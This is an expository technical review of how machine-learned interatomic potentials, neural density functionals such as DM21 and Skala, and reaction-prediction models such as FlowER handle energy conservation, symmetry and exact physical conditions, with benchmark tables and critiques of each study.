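In their main comparison, Bigi and colleagues trained two versions of a network called PET on the same data for liquid water. One version predicts an energy and differentiates it to get the forces, while the other predicts the forces directly. PET has no rotational symmetry built in, so rotational symmetry cannot explain the difference in how the two versions conserve energy. The direct version's force error was also about 30 percent higher.

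In a simulation of isolated water, the temperature should fluctuate around its starting value, as it did with the conservative version. The direct version heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and ORB heated up about ten times faster. If the direct version kept heating at its rate, water at 300 K (27 °C) would pass its normal boiling point after about 10 picoseconds, and many simulations run 100 times longer than that.

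λ predicted the heating only roughly. PET's direct version had a λ of 0.004 and EquiformerV2 one of 0.017, yet their temperatures drifted at similar rates. ORB had a slightly lower λ than EquiformerV2 and drifted much faster. A low λ is therefore no substitute for running the simulation and watching its energy.

A model that is accurate on test data can still fail to find stable structures. Bigi and colleagues describe ORB as more accurate than MACE-MP-0, a general-purpose MACE model trained on less data. But when they used both to find stable structures for small organic molecules, MACE-MP-0 succeeded in 94 percent of cases and ORB in 1 percent. The convergence criteria were strict, and looser ones might have narrowed the gap. On liquid water, the two versions of PET succeeded in 58 and 52 percent of cases, so an accurate direct network can often find a stable structure.

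### The right average temperature, but not for each element

Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes energy to hold the temperature steady. Bigi and colleagues tested whether two kinds of thermostat, both set to 300 K, could hide the heating.

A local thermostat adjusts each atom separately with friction and random kicks. At a weak setting, PET's direct version settled at 313 K and ORB at 351 K. At a setting 100 times stronger, both stayed within half a degree of the target. But the strong friction made water molecules diffuse about five times more slowly, so the simulation needed far more steps to explore the same range of arrangements. The extra steps cancelled the speed gained by predicting the forces directly.

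A global thermostat rescales all the velocities together, which disturbs the motion much less. It kept the average within about 1 K of the target for PET and ORB, but the two elements settled at different temperatures:

| Network | Forces | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | conservative | 300.1 K | 299.6 K | 301.0 K |
| PET | direct | 300.3 K | 295.6 K | 309.9 K |
| ORB | direct | 301.0 K | 336.2 K | 229.5 K |
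| SOAP-BPNN (a simpler network) | direct | 309.7 K | 265.5 K | 399.5 K |

Equipartition requires every kind of atom to have the same temperature at equilibrium. In water simulated with ORB, the hydrogens were at 336 K and the oxygens at 230 K. Water has two hydrogens for each oxygen, so the average was (2 × 336 + 230)/3, or about 301 K, and someone who monitored only the overall temperature would have missed the error.

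Like a corrector, the global thermostat controls only a total. Bigi and colleagues also tried a true energy corrector, which rescaled the velocities after each step to keep the total energy exactly constant. The simulation no longer ran away, but hydrogen and oxygen again had clearly different temperatures. Checking the total energy could no longer reveal the problem, but comparing the two elements' temperatures still did.

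### Correcting fast forces with slow ones

A better fix uses both kinds of force. Bigi and colleagues trained a version of PET that can produce either. They moved the atoms with the direct forces, which take less compute, and used the conservative forces every eight steps to correct the accumulated error. This technique, called multiple time-stepping, dates from 1992. With it, the hydrogen and oxygen temperatures both stayed within about 0.1 K of 300 K under the global thermostat.

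If a conservative step costs F times as much as a direct one, a correction every M steps raises the cost by a factor of

1 + (F − 1)/M

With F = 2 and M = 8, this is 1.125. In practice, the simulation took about 20 percent longer than with direct forces alone. AIhub's *Machine learning for atomic-scale simulations* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, gives the times for simulating a nitrogen molecule on an iron surface. The run took 36 minutes with conservative forces and 21.7 minutes with the combination. It took 17.3 minutes with direct forces alone, but the molecule and surface flew apart.

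Training can also combine the two kinds of force. A network first learns to predict forces directly, which is faster, and then has a shorter final stage in which it computes them by differentiating its predicted energy. Bigi and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of a conservative network with much less training time.

### Which laws a network can learn

Part of the same group has since argued that rotational symmetry, unlike energy conservation, can safely be left out of a network's design. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a PET network with 730 million parameters on three large collections of materials. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals, it scored 0.924 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.925 for the best equivariant network they tested against. PET had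 the lowest error, 0.119, on a measure based on heat conduction.

This is strong evidence that a network can learn rotation well enough for accurate predictions, but the benchmark results came from a partly constrained model. The final model computed its forces as the gradient of an energy, and the researchers averaged its predictions over a grid of rotations. Equivariant networks also remain competitive. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a NequIP network with 32 million parameters that matched PET's error in predicted crystal structures and came close on heat conduction, at 0.129. They put the computing time for training such models on more than 100 million structures at roughly 100 to 750 GPU-hours, so the extra computation equivariance requires is less of an obstacle than it used to be.

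Bigi and colleagues explain the difference between rotation and energy conservation by looking at data augmentation. A developer can rotate a training structure, rotate its known forces in the same way, and add the result to the training data without a new quantum-mechanical calculation. They estimate how many altered copies would cover each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 Å, roughly the distance over which the energy changes noticeably:

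| Change to the structure | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Shifting it within a repeating cell 10 Å wide | (10/0.1)³ = 1,000,000 |
| Relabelling 30 neighbours | 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² |
| Rotating an environment with a radius of 4 Å | 4π × 4²/0.1² ≈ 20,000 |
| Inverting it through a point, which gives a mirror image | 2 |

Learning relabelling this way is infeasible, but learning rotation looks feasible, especially because large datasets already contain similar arrangements in many orientations. The estimate for rotation is probably too low, because it counts only the directions in which the outermost atom can lie. The rest of the structure can also turn around the line to that atom, which at the same resolution multiplies the number by about 250, to 5 million. PET's results are therefore better evidence than this estimate that rotation can be learned.

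Data augmentation can't easily teach a network energy conservation, because the law doesn't determine the forces in an altered structure. It relates the forces in one structure to those in slightly different ones, by requiring that J, the matrix of derivatives of the forces with respect to the atomic positions, be symmetric. For 30 atoms, J is a 90 by 90 matrix, so 4,005 pairs of entries must match. Penalizing every mismatch during training would take too much computation, so a network that predicts forces directly has to learn the law from similar structures that happen to be in its data.

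Rotational errors are also easier to correct in a finished network. Averaging predictions over many orientations reduces them, and in molecular dynamics, randomly rotating the structure at each step is enough to keep them from building up in one direction. Bigi and colleagues found that even accurate direct-force networks often did worse than conservative ones in applications. They recommend direct forces mainly for early training or in combination with conservative forces.

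### Titanium and the cost of exact symmetry

An exact symmetry can keep a geometry optimization at an unstable structure. At high temperatures, titanium forms a body-centred cubic crystal, with an atom at each corner of a cube and one in the middle. At low temperatures, this structure is unstable and a hexagonal one has lower energy. But in a perfect cubic crystal, the forces on each atom cancel by symmetry. An equivariant network reproduces this cancellation exactly, so an optimization that starts from the cubic crystal stays there.

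When Bigi and colleagues let PET optimize the cubic crystal freely, PET's small rotational errors pushed the crystal out of its unstable equilibrium. It collapsed into a stable arrangement close to face-centred cubic, a different structure from the hexagonal one. Averaging over rotations and reflections only delayed the collapse, while removing the force components that broke the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

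The equivariant network correctly predicts zero forces, but an automatic search might then record an unstable crystal as stable. A separate calculation of the crystal's vibrations reveals the instability, because the unstable directions have negative stiffness. PET avoids this problem but can slightly distort crystals that should stay symmetric. In a test on 256,963 materials, the optimized structure kept its initial symmetry, to within 0.01 Å, in 70 percent of cases with conservative forces and 16 percent with direct ones. At a looser tolerance of 0.1 Å, the figures were 88 and 81 percent, so most of the distortions were tiny. They could still cause errors in software that chooses its next calculation according to the crystal's symmetry.

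### Learned laws on unfamiliar structures

A law learned by a network may hold only for structures like its training data. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a benchmark built around physical behaviour instead of average error, tests this by measuring how unusual each arrangement of atoms is compared with a standard training set. In simulations of isolated systems that started at 1,000 K, ORB and EquiformerV2 violated energy conservation more strongly as the structures became more unusual. The simulations also drifted towards more unusual structures over time. This suggests a feedback loop in which false heating moves the atoms into arrangements where the forces are even less conservative. Networks that obtain forces by differentiating an energy showed little sign of either effect.

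Similarly, ORB's predicted forces rotated almost correctly with familiar crystals, but the error grew for unfamiliar ones. Networks with rotational symmetry built in had no such error for either.

However, building exact symmetry into a model did not always make the results of longer calculations symmetric. When an atom in a simple metal hops into an empty neighbouring site, the energy along its path should be symmetric about the midpoint. *MLIP Arena* reports no strong link between built-in equivariance and the symmetry of the computed energy profile. Equivariance guarantees equal energies for two mirror-image structures, but the path search may not find structures that are exact mirror images.

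### Fourteen tests that need no reference calculation

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, collected fourteen tests, which they call probes, of properties that they argue the true potential must have for any material. Five concern symmetry and related properties, five the consistency of energies, forces and stresses, three the statistics of thermal motion, and one the smoothness of the energy. Each test measures a deviation d from a known target and converts it into a score:

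score = exp(−d/d₀)

where d₀ is a fixed tolerance for that test. A perfect result scores 1, and a deviation equal to the tolerance scores 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean, so failing one test badly pulls down the whole result. In October 2026, Hänseroth and Dreßler published scores for 64 pretrained potentials, each tested on small structures of ten elements.

The rotation test applies eight random rotations to a cluster of 13 atoms and checks that the predicted energy stays the same and the predicted forces rotate with the cluster. An equivariant network passes this test by construction.

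For each chosen pair of atomic movements, the reciprocity test measures the change in force along one when the atoms are displaced along the other, then repeats the measurement with the two swapped. The two responses must match, so the test directly checks whether the force Jacobian J is symmetric. Any network that computes forces by differentiating an energy passes the test by construction.

The three-atom test covers something that neither design guarantees. It calculates the part of the energy that depends on all three atoms at once:

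E₃ = E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(BC) − E(AC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

As atom B moves away, the three-atom energy E₃ must go to zero. The test also deducts points if E₃ doesn't fall steadily, but this requirement is less well justified, because E₃ could change sign on the way to zero without breaking any exact law. The final score also includes another test of whether J is symmetric, which compares wᵀJu with uᵀJw for random directions u and w. This takes only four force calculations per pair of directions, however many atoms there are.

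| Test | Satisfied by construction if | MACE-MP-0 (large) | PET-OAM-XL | ORB-v3 (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | the network is equivariant | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Reciprocity | the forces are the gradient of an energy | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.129 |
| Three atoms | no standard design guarantees it | 0.900 | 0.616 | 0.362 |

Overall scores ranged from 0.95 for the best MACE model to 0.01 for ORB-v2. PET-OAM-XL, a large PET network, did well on most tests, with an ordinary average of 0.75, but the rotation test reduced its overall score to 0.11. That test uses tolerances of 1 meV for the energy and 1 meV/Å for the forces. The score rounds to zero once the two deviations add up to about eight times the tolerance, so a modest error and a huge one can both score zero. Since PET matches the best equivariant networks on other benchmarks, its low overall score reflects the strictness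 of the rotation test more than the network's usefulness.

Measurement error can lower a model's score on a property that its design guarantees. One version of ORB-v3 computes forces by differentiating an energy, so its J should be symmetric, but it scored only 0.42 on reciprocity. Many of the networks calculate with about seven significant digits, which forces the test to use larger displacements and adds numerical error. Hänseroth and Dreßler therefore treat such scores as lower limits.

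Their most striking claim has a similar weakness. They report that no pretrained network gives the right stiffness at its own stable structures. At such a structure, an isolated cluster should have exactly six directions without stiffness, three that move it and three that rotate it. The best network scored 0.86. But if moving or rotating the cluster leaves a network's energy exactly unchanged, as with MACE, these six directions are mathematically guaranteed at a true minimum, so some of the shortfall must have another cause. One possible cause is the counting rule, which treats every direction with less than 1 percent of the largest stiffness as having none. This rule would also lower the score of a real cluster with a very soft vibration.

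Some networks build in rotational symmetry but not mirror symmetry. One of the fourteen tests uses a crystal in which mirror symmetry rules out a particular shear stress. The UMA models, a family of large general-purpose potentials, scored between 0.13 and 0.18 on it. Bigi and colleagues estimate that learning inversion requires only one extra copy of each structure, so models can fail to learn even a symmetry that is easy to teach. Averaging the stress over the crystal and its inverted copy fixes the problem but doubles the computation.

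Other tests do little to distinguish the networks. One runs a simulation forwards, reverses all the velocities, and checks whether the atoms return to where they started. The usual time-stepping method is reversible for any force that depends only on position, whether or not it conserves energy, so even the direct-force networks scored at least 0.70. The three tests of thermal motion mostly measured random variation because their simulations were short, though the worst direct-force networks still stood out.

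### A lower test error and a failed simulation

Fine-tuning gave the clearest evidence that such tests are useful. Hänseroth and Dreßler trained the small version of MACE-MP-0 further on 572 quantum-mechanical calculations for molybdenum disulfide, a layered crystal. They wanted to improve the model's poor prediction of the energy barrier that a sulfur atom must cross to jump into an empty site.

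They fine-tuned it in three ways. The simplest adjusted all the weights freely and had a force error of 0.055 eV/Å on held-out structures. The second, LoRA, froze the original weights and trained small additions to them, and had an error of 0.060. The third kept training on some of the original data alongside the new data, and had an error of 0.151. All three had lower errors than the original model and reproduced the energy barrier well, so a researcher would normally have chosen the first, which had the lowest error.

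The overall scores gave a different ranking. The original model scored 0.91, the LoRA version 0.88, the version that kept some of the old data 0.99, and the version with freely adjusted weights 0.04. The freely adjusted version still passed the tests of rotation, mirror symmetry and conservative forces to within rounding error, because the model's design guarantees these properties even after fine-tuning. It failed on properties that the design does not guarantee, including the three-atom test, where it scored below 10⁻¹². With fourteen tests, one score that low limits the overall score to 0.14, however good the others are.

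Hänseroth and Dreßler then used all four models to simulate a crystal of sulfur rings at 300 K. Three completed 10,000 steps. The freely fine-tuned model heated the crystal to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps, and at step 140 the atoms' coordinates were no longer finite numbers. Unlike ORB's heating, this failure occurred with conservative forces. A likely explanation is that training on one narrow system left false valleys in V elsewhere. Atoms that fall into a false valley speed up while their total energy stays the same, so a check on energy conservation might not detect the problem.

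These results come from one base model, one fine-tuning dataset and one sulfur crystal, so they don't show how often a low score predicts a failed simulation. A poor result on a single test didn't always lead to failure, since the LoRA version scored only 0.20 for smoothness and still completed its run. But the tests take minutes and need no new quantum-mechanical calculations, so they are worth running as a precaution after each stage of fine-tuning.

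None of the fourteen tests can show that a potential's energies are correct for the material it is meant to describe. A network that gave copper's energies for iron could pass them all. The Lennard-Jones formula scored 0.99 overall, higher than any pretrained network, although it describes real materials poorly. A perfect potential with every energy, force and stress doubled would still pass every test, because the tests only compare the potential with itself.

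Finding such errors requires a comparison with experiments or trusted calculations. In a materials benchmark by Kavanagh and colleagues, the most accurate NequIP network had an average energy error of 19.7 meV per atom over all compounds, but about 27 to 48 meV per atom for those containing vanadium, chromium, manganese or iron. They link part of the problem to a correction that the training calculations apply to some compounds of these metals but not others. A smooth, symmetric and conservative potential could reproduce the resulting errors and still get a perfect score.

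## Learned density functionals in quantum chemistry

Most of the potentials in the previous section learned from density functional theory (DFT), so they inherit its errors. DFT calculates the energy of the electrons in a molecule or crystal from their density n(r), the number of electrons per unit volume at each point r. This avoids solving the full quantum-mechanical equations, whose cost grows exponentially with the number of electrons. The energy is

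E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + U[n] + E_xc[n]

where T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they didn't interact, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the ordinary electrical repulsion within the density. A program varies the density until E reaches its minimum, which gives both the energy and the density. The last term, the exchange–correlation energy E_xc, covers the remaining quantum effects. It is a functional, a rule that turns a whole density into a single number. Its exact form is unknown, and chemists have proposed hundreds of approximations.

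### Three conditions on an unknown formula

Researchers have proved many properties of the exact functional, called exact conditions, without knowing its formula. *Seven Useful Questions in Density Functional Theory* (2022) explains that some of these conditions describe special limits, such as electrons spread evenly through space, while others hold for any system of electrons.

One condition concerns the sign of the correlation energy E_c, the part of E_xc that comes from electrons avoiding each other. Avoidance can only lower the energy, so

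E_c[n] ≤ 0

Another describes what happens when the density is compressed by a factor γ greater than 1. The exchange energy E_x, which is the rest of E_xc, must grow by exactly that factor, and the correlation energy can grow by no more than that:

E_x[n_γ] = γE_x[n], E_c[n_γ] ≥ γE_c[n]

The correlation energy of a helium atom is about −0.042 hartrees (−26 kcal/mol), so compressing the atom's density by a factor of two can't lower that energy below −0.084 hartrees.

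A third condition requires the energy to change in a straight line between whole numbers of electrons:

E(N + δ) = (1 − δ)E(N) + δE(N + 1), for δ between 0 and 1

No isolated atom has half an electron, but when two distant protons share one electron, each has half. A hydrogen atom has an energy of −0.5 hartrees and a bare proton has zero, so each half should have an energy of −0.25, for a total of −0.5. If a functional gives −0.29 for each half, the total is 0.08 hartrees, or 50 kcal/mol, too low. Chemists usually want errors below 1 kcal/mol. Yang (2013), in *Extension of many-electron theory and approximate density functionals to fractional charges*, traces many major failures of common functionals to violations of this condition and a similar one for spin.

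### Building from conditions or fitting to data

Developers have long disagreed about how to use such conditions. Some construct a functional to satisfy as many as possible, while others fit a flexible formula to accurate energies.

SCAN is the best-known product of the first approach. *Strongly Constrained and Appropriately Normed Semilocal Density Functional* (2015) lists the 17 conditions SCAN satisfies, six for exchange, six for correlation and five for both together. These are all the known conditions that a meta-GGA can satisfy. A meta-GGA is a functional that uses the density at each point, how steeply it changes, and a local measure of kinetic energy. According to *Benchmark tests of a strongly constrained semilocal functional* (2016), SCAN's developers met the scaling condition through their choice of variables, then joined formulas for different kinds of bonding without breaking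 the other conditions. They made the remaining choices using "norms", simple systems whose exact energies are known.

SCAN meets the conditions but is still hard to use, because its formula can oscillate within atoms and calculations therefore need very fine grids. Later versions such as r²SCAN changed the formula to reduce this problem.

In 2017, Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues argued in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional* that fitting had taken the field in the wrong direction. They took the electron densities that 128 functionals predict for small atoms and ions and compared them with accurate densities. The predicted densities improved until the early 2000s, then got worse as developers fitted more flexible formulas to energies, even as the energies kept improving.

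An accurate energy is weak evidence of an accurate density. The energy is at a minimum, so a small error in the density changes the energy only in proportion to the square of that error. An error in the functional can also cancel the effect of a bad density on the energy.

*Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path* (2017) disputed the conclusion within weeks. *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017) agrees that an exact functional must give the right energy and density and satisfy every condition, but questions whether each step towards it must improve them all. A functional could become less accurate in one respect while the field still converged on the exact one. That is a fair objection to the word "straying", but densities still need to be tested separately. The original test also used small, compact ions, which may be a poor guide to the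 densities in ordinary molecules.

### DM21 and fractional electrons

Kirkpatrick, McMorrow and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind combined the two approaches in *Pushing the frontiers of density functionals by solving the fractional electron problem*. They trained their neural functional, DM21, on accurate molecular energies and on artificial atoms with fractional charges and spins, whose correct energies follow from exact conditions. These artificial atoms act as a soft constraint on the functional. One example is a hydrogen atom with half a spin-up and half a spin-down electron, which must have the same energy as an ordinary hydrogen atom. This situation arises when a hydrogen molecule is pulled apart.

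Gerasimov, Medvedev and colleagues objected in 2022 that the results did not show DM21 could generalise beyond its training data. They argued that about half of its bond-breaking benchmark overlapped with that data, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues disputed. Modelling two atoms pulled far apart is nearly the same problem as modelling two separate atoms with fractional charges or spins, so success on such a pair is weak evidence that DM21 works for larger molecules.

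DM21's score on ordinary chemistry has a similar weakness. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DM21 has an average error of 3.97 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical energies, but DM21's training data included part of that collection.

### What Skala builds in and what it learns

Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, developed a newer neural functional called Skala. Version 1.1 learned from about 400,000 accurate energy differences, up from 150,000 for version 1.0. With a few exceptions, such as two-atom systems, they removed training molecules that matched those in their main tests, so Skala's scores are better evidence of generalisation than DM21's.

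Skala calculates the energy as

E_xc = −0.93 ∫ (n↑^(4/3) + n↓^(4/3)) f dr

where n↑ and n↓ are the densities of the two spins. The network supplies only f, a number between 0 and 2 at each point. To calculate it, the network combines information from that point with information from elsewhere in the molecule, which passes through points at the nuclei.

This formula builds in a scaling condition for highly compressed densities, and size consistency, which means that the energy of two distant molecules is the sum of their separate energies. Luise and colleagues also say that the limit on f enforces the Lieb–Oxford bound, which in its usual form is

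E_xc ≥ −1.68 ∫ n^(4/3) dr

The limit guarantees this when the two spins have equal densities, since f = 2 everywhere then gives −1.48 on the right. But if all the electrons have the same spin, f = 2 gives −1.86, which breaks the bound by 11 percent, so the limit alone does not guarantee the bound for every density. A breach is unlikely in practice, because a hydrogen atom needs an average f of only about 1.17.

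Skala can also learn physical conditions that its design doesn't enforce. For example, the kinetic part of the correlation energy can't be negative, because electrons move faster to avoid each other. In tests on several atoms, a version trained only on atomization energies (the energies needed to split molecules into atoms) largely violated this condition. Training on the full dataset removed the violations and brought the values close to the available reference values. Nothing in the training required the condition to hold, so testing it was an informative independent check, though tests on a few atoms can't establish that it always holds.

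The table compares Skala with r²SCAN and two hybrids, which are fitted functionals that add a more computationally demanding calculation of exchange. All values are average errors in kcal/mol, and those for GMTKN55 are weighted.

| Functional | GMTKN55 | Atomization energies | Self-interaction problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | 7.25 | 4.51 | 18.17 |
| M06-2X | 4.83 | 3.01 | 8.67 |
| ωB97M-V | 3.23 | 2.06 | 10.75 |
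| Skala 1.1 | 2.80 | 1.23 | 12.68 |

Skala had the lowest error on 32 of the 55 sets in GMTKN55 and takes about as much computing time as r²SCAN on a graphics processor. Its average error in atomization energies was 0.92 kcal/mol for 183 ordinary molecules, but 4.61 kcal/mol for 17 molecules whose electrons are harder to describe and for which it had no comparable training data.

The last column covers cases such as two positively charged fragments sharing an electron, where the straight-line condition matters most. Skala does not have this condition built in and was not trained on fractional charges, and both hybrids did better on these cases. A functional can therefore have a low average error and still make a large error that is predictable from a known condition.

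Luise and colleagues also addressed Medvedev's warning about densities. They first trained Skala on densities from an older functional, then more briefly on densities it produced itself. Once all the calculations converged, the errors in energy and density fell together. They checked the density using the dipole moments of 151 structures, a measure of how unevenly charge is distributed. Skala's typical error was 4.4 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the best hybrid.

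This is good evidence that improving the energies did not make the densities worse, but a dipole moment reduces a whole density to one quantity. An isolated atom has no dipole moment, however wrong its predicted density is, so this test could not detect the errors that Medvedev and colleagues found in atoms.

Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* reports that Skala is available in the simulation program CP2K and that work is under way to add it to four others. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) covers liquids and solids as well as molecules. Skala was trained on atoms, molecules and small clusters, so its accuracy on molecules is not enough to show that it works for crystals.

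### Whether breaking a condition matters

Pederson and Burke (2023), in *The difference between molecules and materials*, asked why developers of functionals for materials rely on exact conditions while many who work on molecules ignore them. They tested about half a dozen conditions on hundreds of functionals by searching a fine grid of densities and gradients.

Many fitted functionals satisfied many of the conditions at realistic densities, even though their developers had not imposed them. Functionals built from conditions also satisfied some others that had not been imposed. Fitting to real molecules can therefore make a functional satisfy a condition where it matters, and a violation at densities that no molecule has may do no harm.

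The search also used a stricter test than the conditions require. The sign condition applies to the total correlation energy, but the search checked the sign of the contribution at every point. Passing this test guarantees that the total has the correct sign, but a functional that fails at some points can still satisfy the condition, because negative contributions elsewhere can outweigh the positive ones.

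### Proving a condition over a whole range

A grid search can miss a violation between two grid points. *Towards Verifying Exact Conditions for Implementations of Density Functional Approximations* (Helal, Tao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with XCVerifier, a program that tries to prove that a functional satisfies a condition over a whole range of inputs.

Many functionals take two numbers as inputs: r_s, which is large where the density is low, and s, which measures how steeply the density changes. XCVerifier converts the functional's code into a formula and uses dReal, an automated solver, to search for values of r_s between 0.0001 and 5 and s between 0 and 5 that break the condition. If dReal proves that there are none, the condition holds throughout that range. If dReal reports a possible violation, XCVerifier substitutes the values into the condition to check it, because dReal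 allows a small numerical tolerance. XCVerifier then divides the range into smaller parts and repeats the search, which also helps when dReal runs out of time.

Helal and colleagues tested five functionals on seven conditions, of which 31 combinations applied:

| Functional | Proved | Violated | Partly proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBE | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| LYP | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AM05 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
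| SCAN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| VWN RPA | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

PBE violated only one condition, which is a conjecture. LYP adapts an older formula whose constants Colle and Salvetti had fitted to helium. It failed all five conditions that applied to it, including the sign condition, which it violated wherever s was above about 1.66. Yet chemists have used LYP for decades as part of B3LYP, one of the most popular functionals for molecules. Where XCVerifier produced a result, it agreed with the grid search.

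SCAN's seven undecided results are not evidence against it. Its formula contains more than 1,000 operations, and the solver timed out even on the sign condition. One counterexample is enough to refute a condition, but a proof must cover every input, so it can be easier to show that a functional violates a condition than to prove that it satisfies one.

A functional can satisfy all seven conditions and still be inaccurate. Setting the correlation energy to zero satisfies the five conditions on correlation, and adding the simplest formula for exchange satisfies the other two. That functional would omit all 26 kcal/mol of helium's correlation energy.

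XCVerifier can't check Skala in its current form. It reads short formulas from Libxc, a standard library of functionals, and these formulas treat each point separately. Skala has 385,217 adjustable parameters, and its value at one point depends on the density elsewhere, so two or three input numbers can't describe all the cases. A proof is easy only for properties guaranteed by the design, such as f staying between 0 and 2. For the others, testers can check many sample densities, but they can't rule out violations at densities they didn't sample.

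*Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026) also uses sampling to check meta-GGAs found by AI agents. One test swaps the two spins in an oxygen molecule and requires the energy density at every point to stay the same to within 0.00001 hartrees. Another uses evenly spread electrons at four densities and allows an exchange error of up to 0.5 percent. The paper calls the conditions "essential guardrails", based on searches run without penalties for breaking them. However, passing the same tests is not an independent check once the search penalises violations, and the second test does not cover densities between the four it samples. A solver could try to check those densities if the new formulas are simpler than SCAN's.

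## Predicting the products of chemical reactions

A chemical reaction rearranges atoms and electrons without creating or destroying any. When hydroxide reacts with chloromethane, for example, the oxygen replaces the chlorine on the carbon atom:

CH₃Cl + OH⁻ → CH₃OH + Cl⁻

Both sides have one carbon, four hydrogens, one oxygen, one chlorine and a total charge of −1.

Many models treat predicting a reaction like translating a sentence. They read the starting molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as text, and write the products one symbol at a time. SMILES usually leaves out hydrogens, so methanol is written CO and ethanol CCO. If the correct product is methanol, a model that writes one C too many predicts ethanol, which has one carbon and two hydrogens more than the starting molecules can supply. Ethanol is a real substance with a valid SMILES string, so checking the output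 alone would miss the mistake, but counting atoms on both sides of the reaction catches it.

### The bond-electron matrix

*Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws* (Joung, Fong and colleagues, 2025) presents FlowER, a model that avoids this problem by keeping a fixed list of atoms and predicting only how their electrons move.

FlowER records the electrons in a bond-electron matrix, which Dugundji and Ugi introduced in 1973. Every atom has a row and a column. The diagonal entries count the outer electrons that an atom doesn't share, and the other entries give the order of the bond between two atoms (1 for a single bond, 2 for a double one). This is the matrix for hydroxide and chloromethane, without the hydrogens, whose bonds don't change:

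| | O | C | Cl |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cl | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The bond between carbon and chlorine appears twice, once in each atom's row. A single bond consists of two electrons, so adding up the whole matrix counts every electron once and gives 14. In the reaction, the oxygen uses two of its own electrons to bond with the carbon, and the chlorine leaves with both electrons of its old bond:

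| Entries | Before | Halfway | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared electrons on O | 6 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| O–C bond (two entries) | 0 + 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 | +2 |
| C–Cl bond (two entries) | 1 + 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 + 0 | −2 |
| Unshared electrons on Cl | 6 | 7 | 8 | +2 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The changes add up to zero, as they must in any reaction. Since the atoms are also fixed, the total charge can't change either.

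### How FlowER moves electrons

FlowER learns these changes by flow matching, a method that trains a network to gradually turn one state into another. In training, the network receives a matrix partway between the known start and end of a step, plus random noise that sums to zero. It learns to predict the full change from start to end, and its design forces the predicted changes to sum to zero. To predict a new reaction, FlowER starts from the reactants' matrix, adds a small fraction of the predicted change, and repeats until it reaches the end of the step. Different noise can lead to different products, so FlowER runs many times and ranks the products by how often they appear.

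The resulting matrix contains fractions, but a molecule's matrix must contain whole numbers. Suppose the reaction above ends with 4.2 electrons on the oxygen, 7.0 on the chlorine, and 1.4 in each of the two entries for the new bond. These add up to 14, but ordinary rounding gives 4, 7, 1 and 1, which add up to 13. FlowER therefore applies a corrector that rounds some entries the other way to preserve the total. If it raises only one of the 1.4s to 2, the total is 14, but the bond has three electrons and the matrix doesn't describe a valid molecule.

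About 5 percent of FlowER's outputs are invalid, even though they all conserve atoms and electrons. Some contain a negative number of electrons or an atom with too many bonds. FlowER's design doesn't enforce how many bonds each element can form, so the model has to learn this from data.

Each run of this procedure gives one elementary step, a single rearrangement of electrons. FlowER builds a full sequence of steps, called a mechanism, by feeding the products of each step back in as the next starting point until it predicts no further change. For one patent reaction from 2024, it reached both recorded products in ten steps, although its training data didn't include that type of reaction. But FlowER rarely succeeded on unfamiliar reactions. In a narrow search on 22,000 patent reactions that standard software couldn't classify, it found the recorded product for 351.

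### Accuracy with and without conservation

Patents seldom record the individual steps of a reaction, so Joung and colleagues wrote about 1,200 templates for common steps. They started from about 1.1 million reactions in US patents and applied the templates to the starting molecules, which produced 1.4 million training steps from about 250,000 reactions. Nobody observed these steps directly. They reflect what chemists believe happens, so a high score on them partly measures agreement with the templates.

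The table compares FlowER with two models that generate SMILES, Molecular Transformer and Graph2SMILES, and with two successors from late 2026. *Mechanism-Level Chemical Reaction Simulation with Electron Bookkeeping Transformer* (Cao, Luo and Coley, 2026) introduced BOOKKEEPER, which moves whole electrons one at a time and so needs no rounding. *Neural Petri flows for chemical reactions* (Escrig Molina and Probst, 2026) introduced Neural Petri Flow, which also blocks any move that would give an atom too many bonds. All values are percentages.

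| Model | Conservation built in | Correct step ranked first | Every step of a mechanism ranked first | Every step in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Transformer | no | 88.8 | 88.3 | 97.6 |
| Graph2SMILES | no | 89.1 | 92.5 | 97.8 |
| FlowER | yes | 88.5 | 89.0 | 97.4 |
| FlowER-large | yes | 89.7 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| BOOKKEEPER | yes | 90.7 | 88.5 | 96.1 |
| Neural Petri Flow | yes | 90.5 | 94.5 | 99.5 |

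No model can score above about 91.3 percent on single steps, because the same molecules sometimes have more than one recorded next step. All six models are close to this limit, and Graph2SMILES matched the larger version of FlowER on whole mechanisms. Building in conservation therefore did not clearly improve accuracy on familiar reactions.

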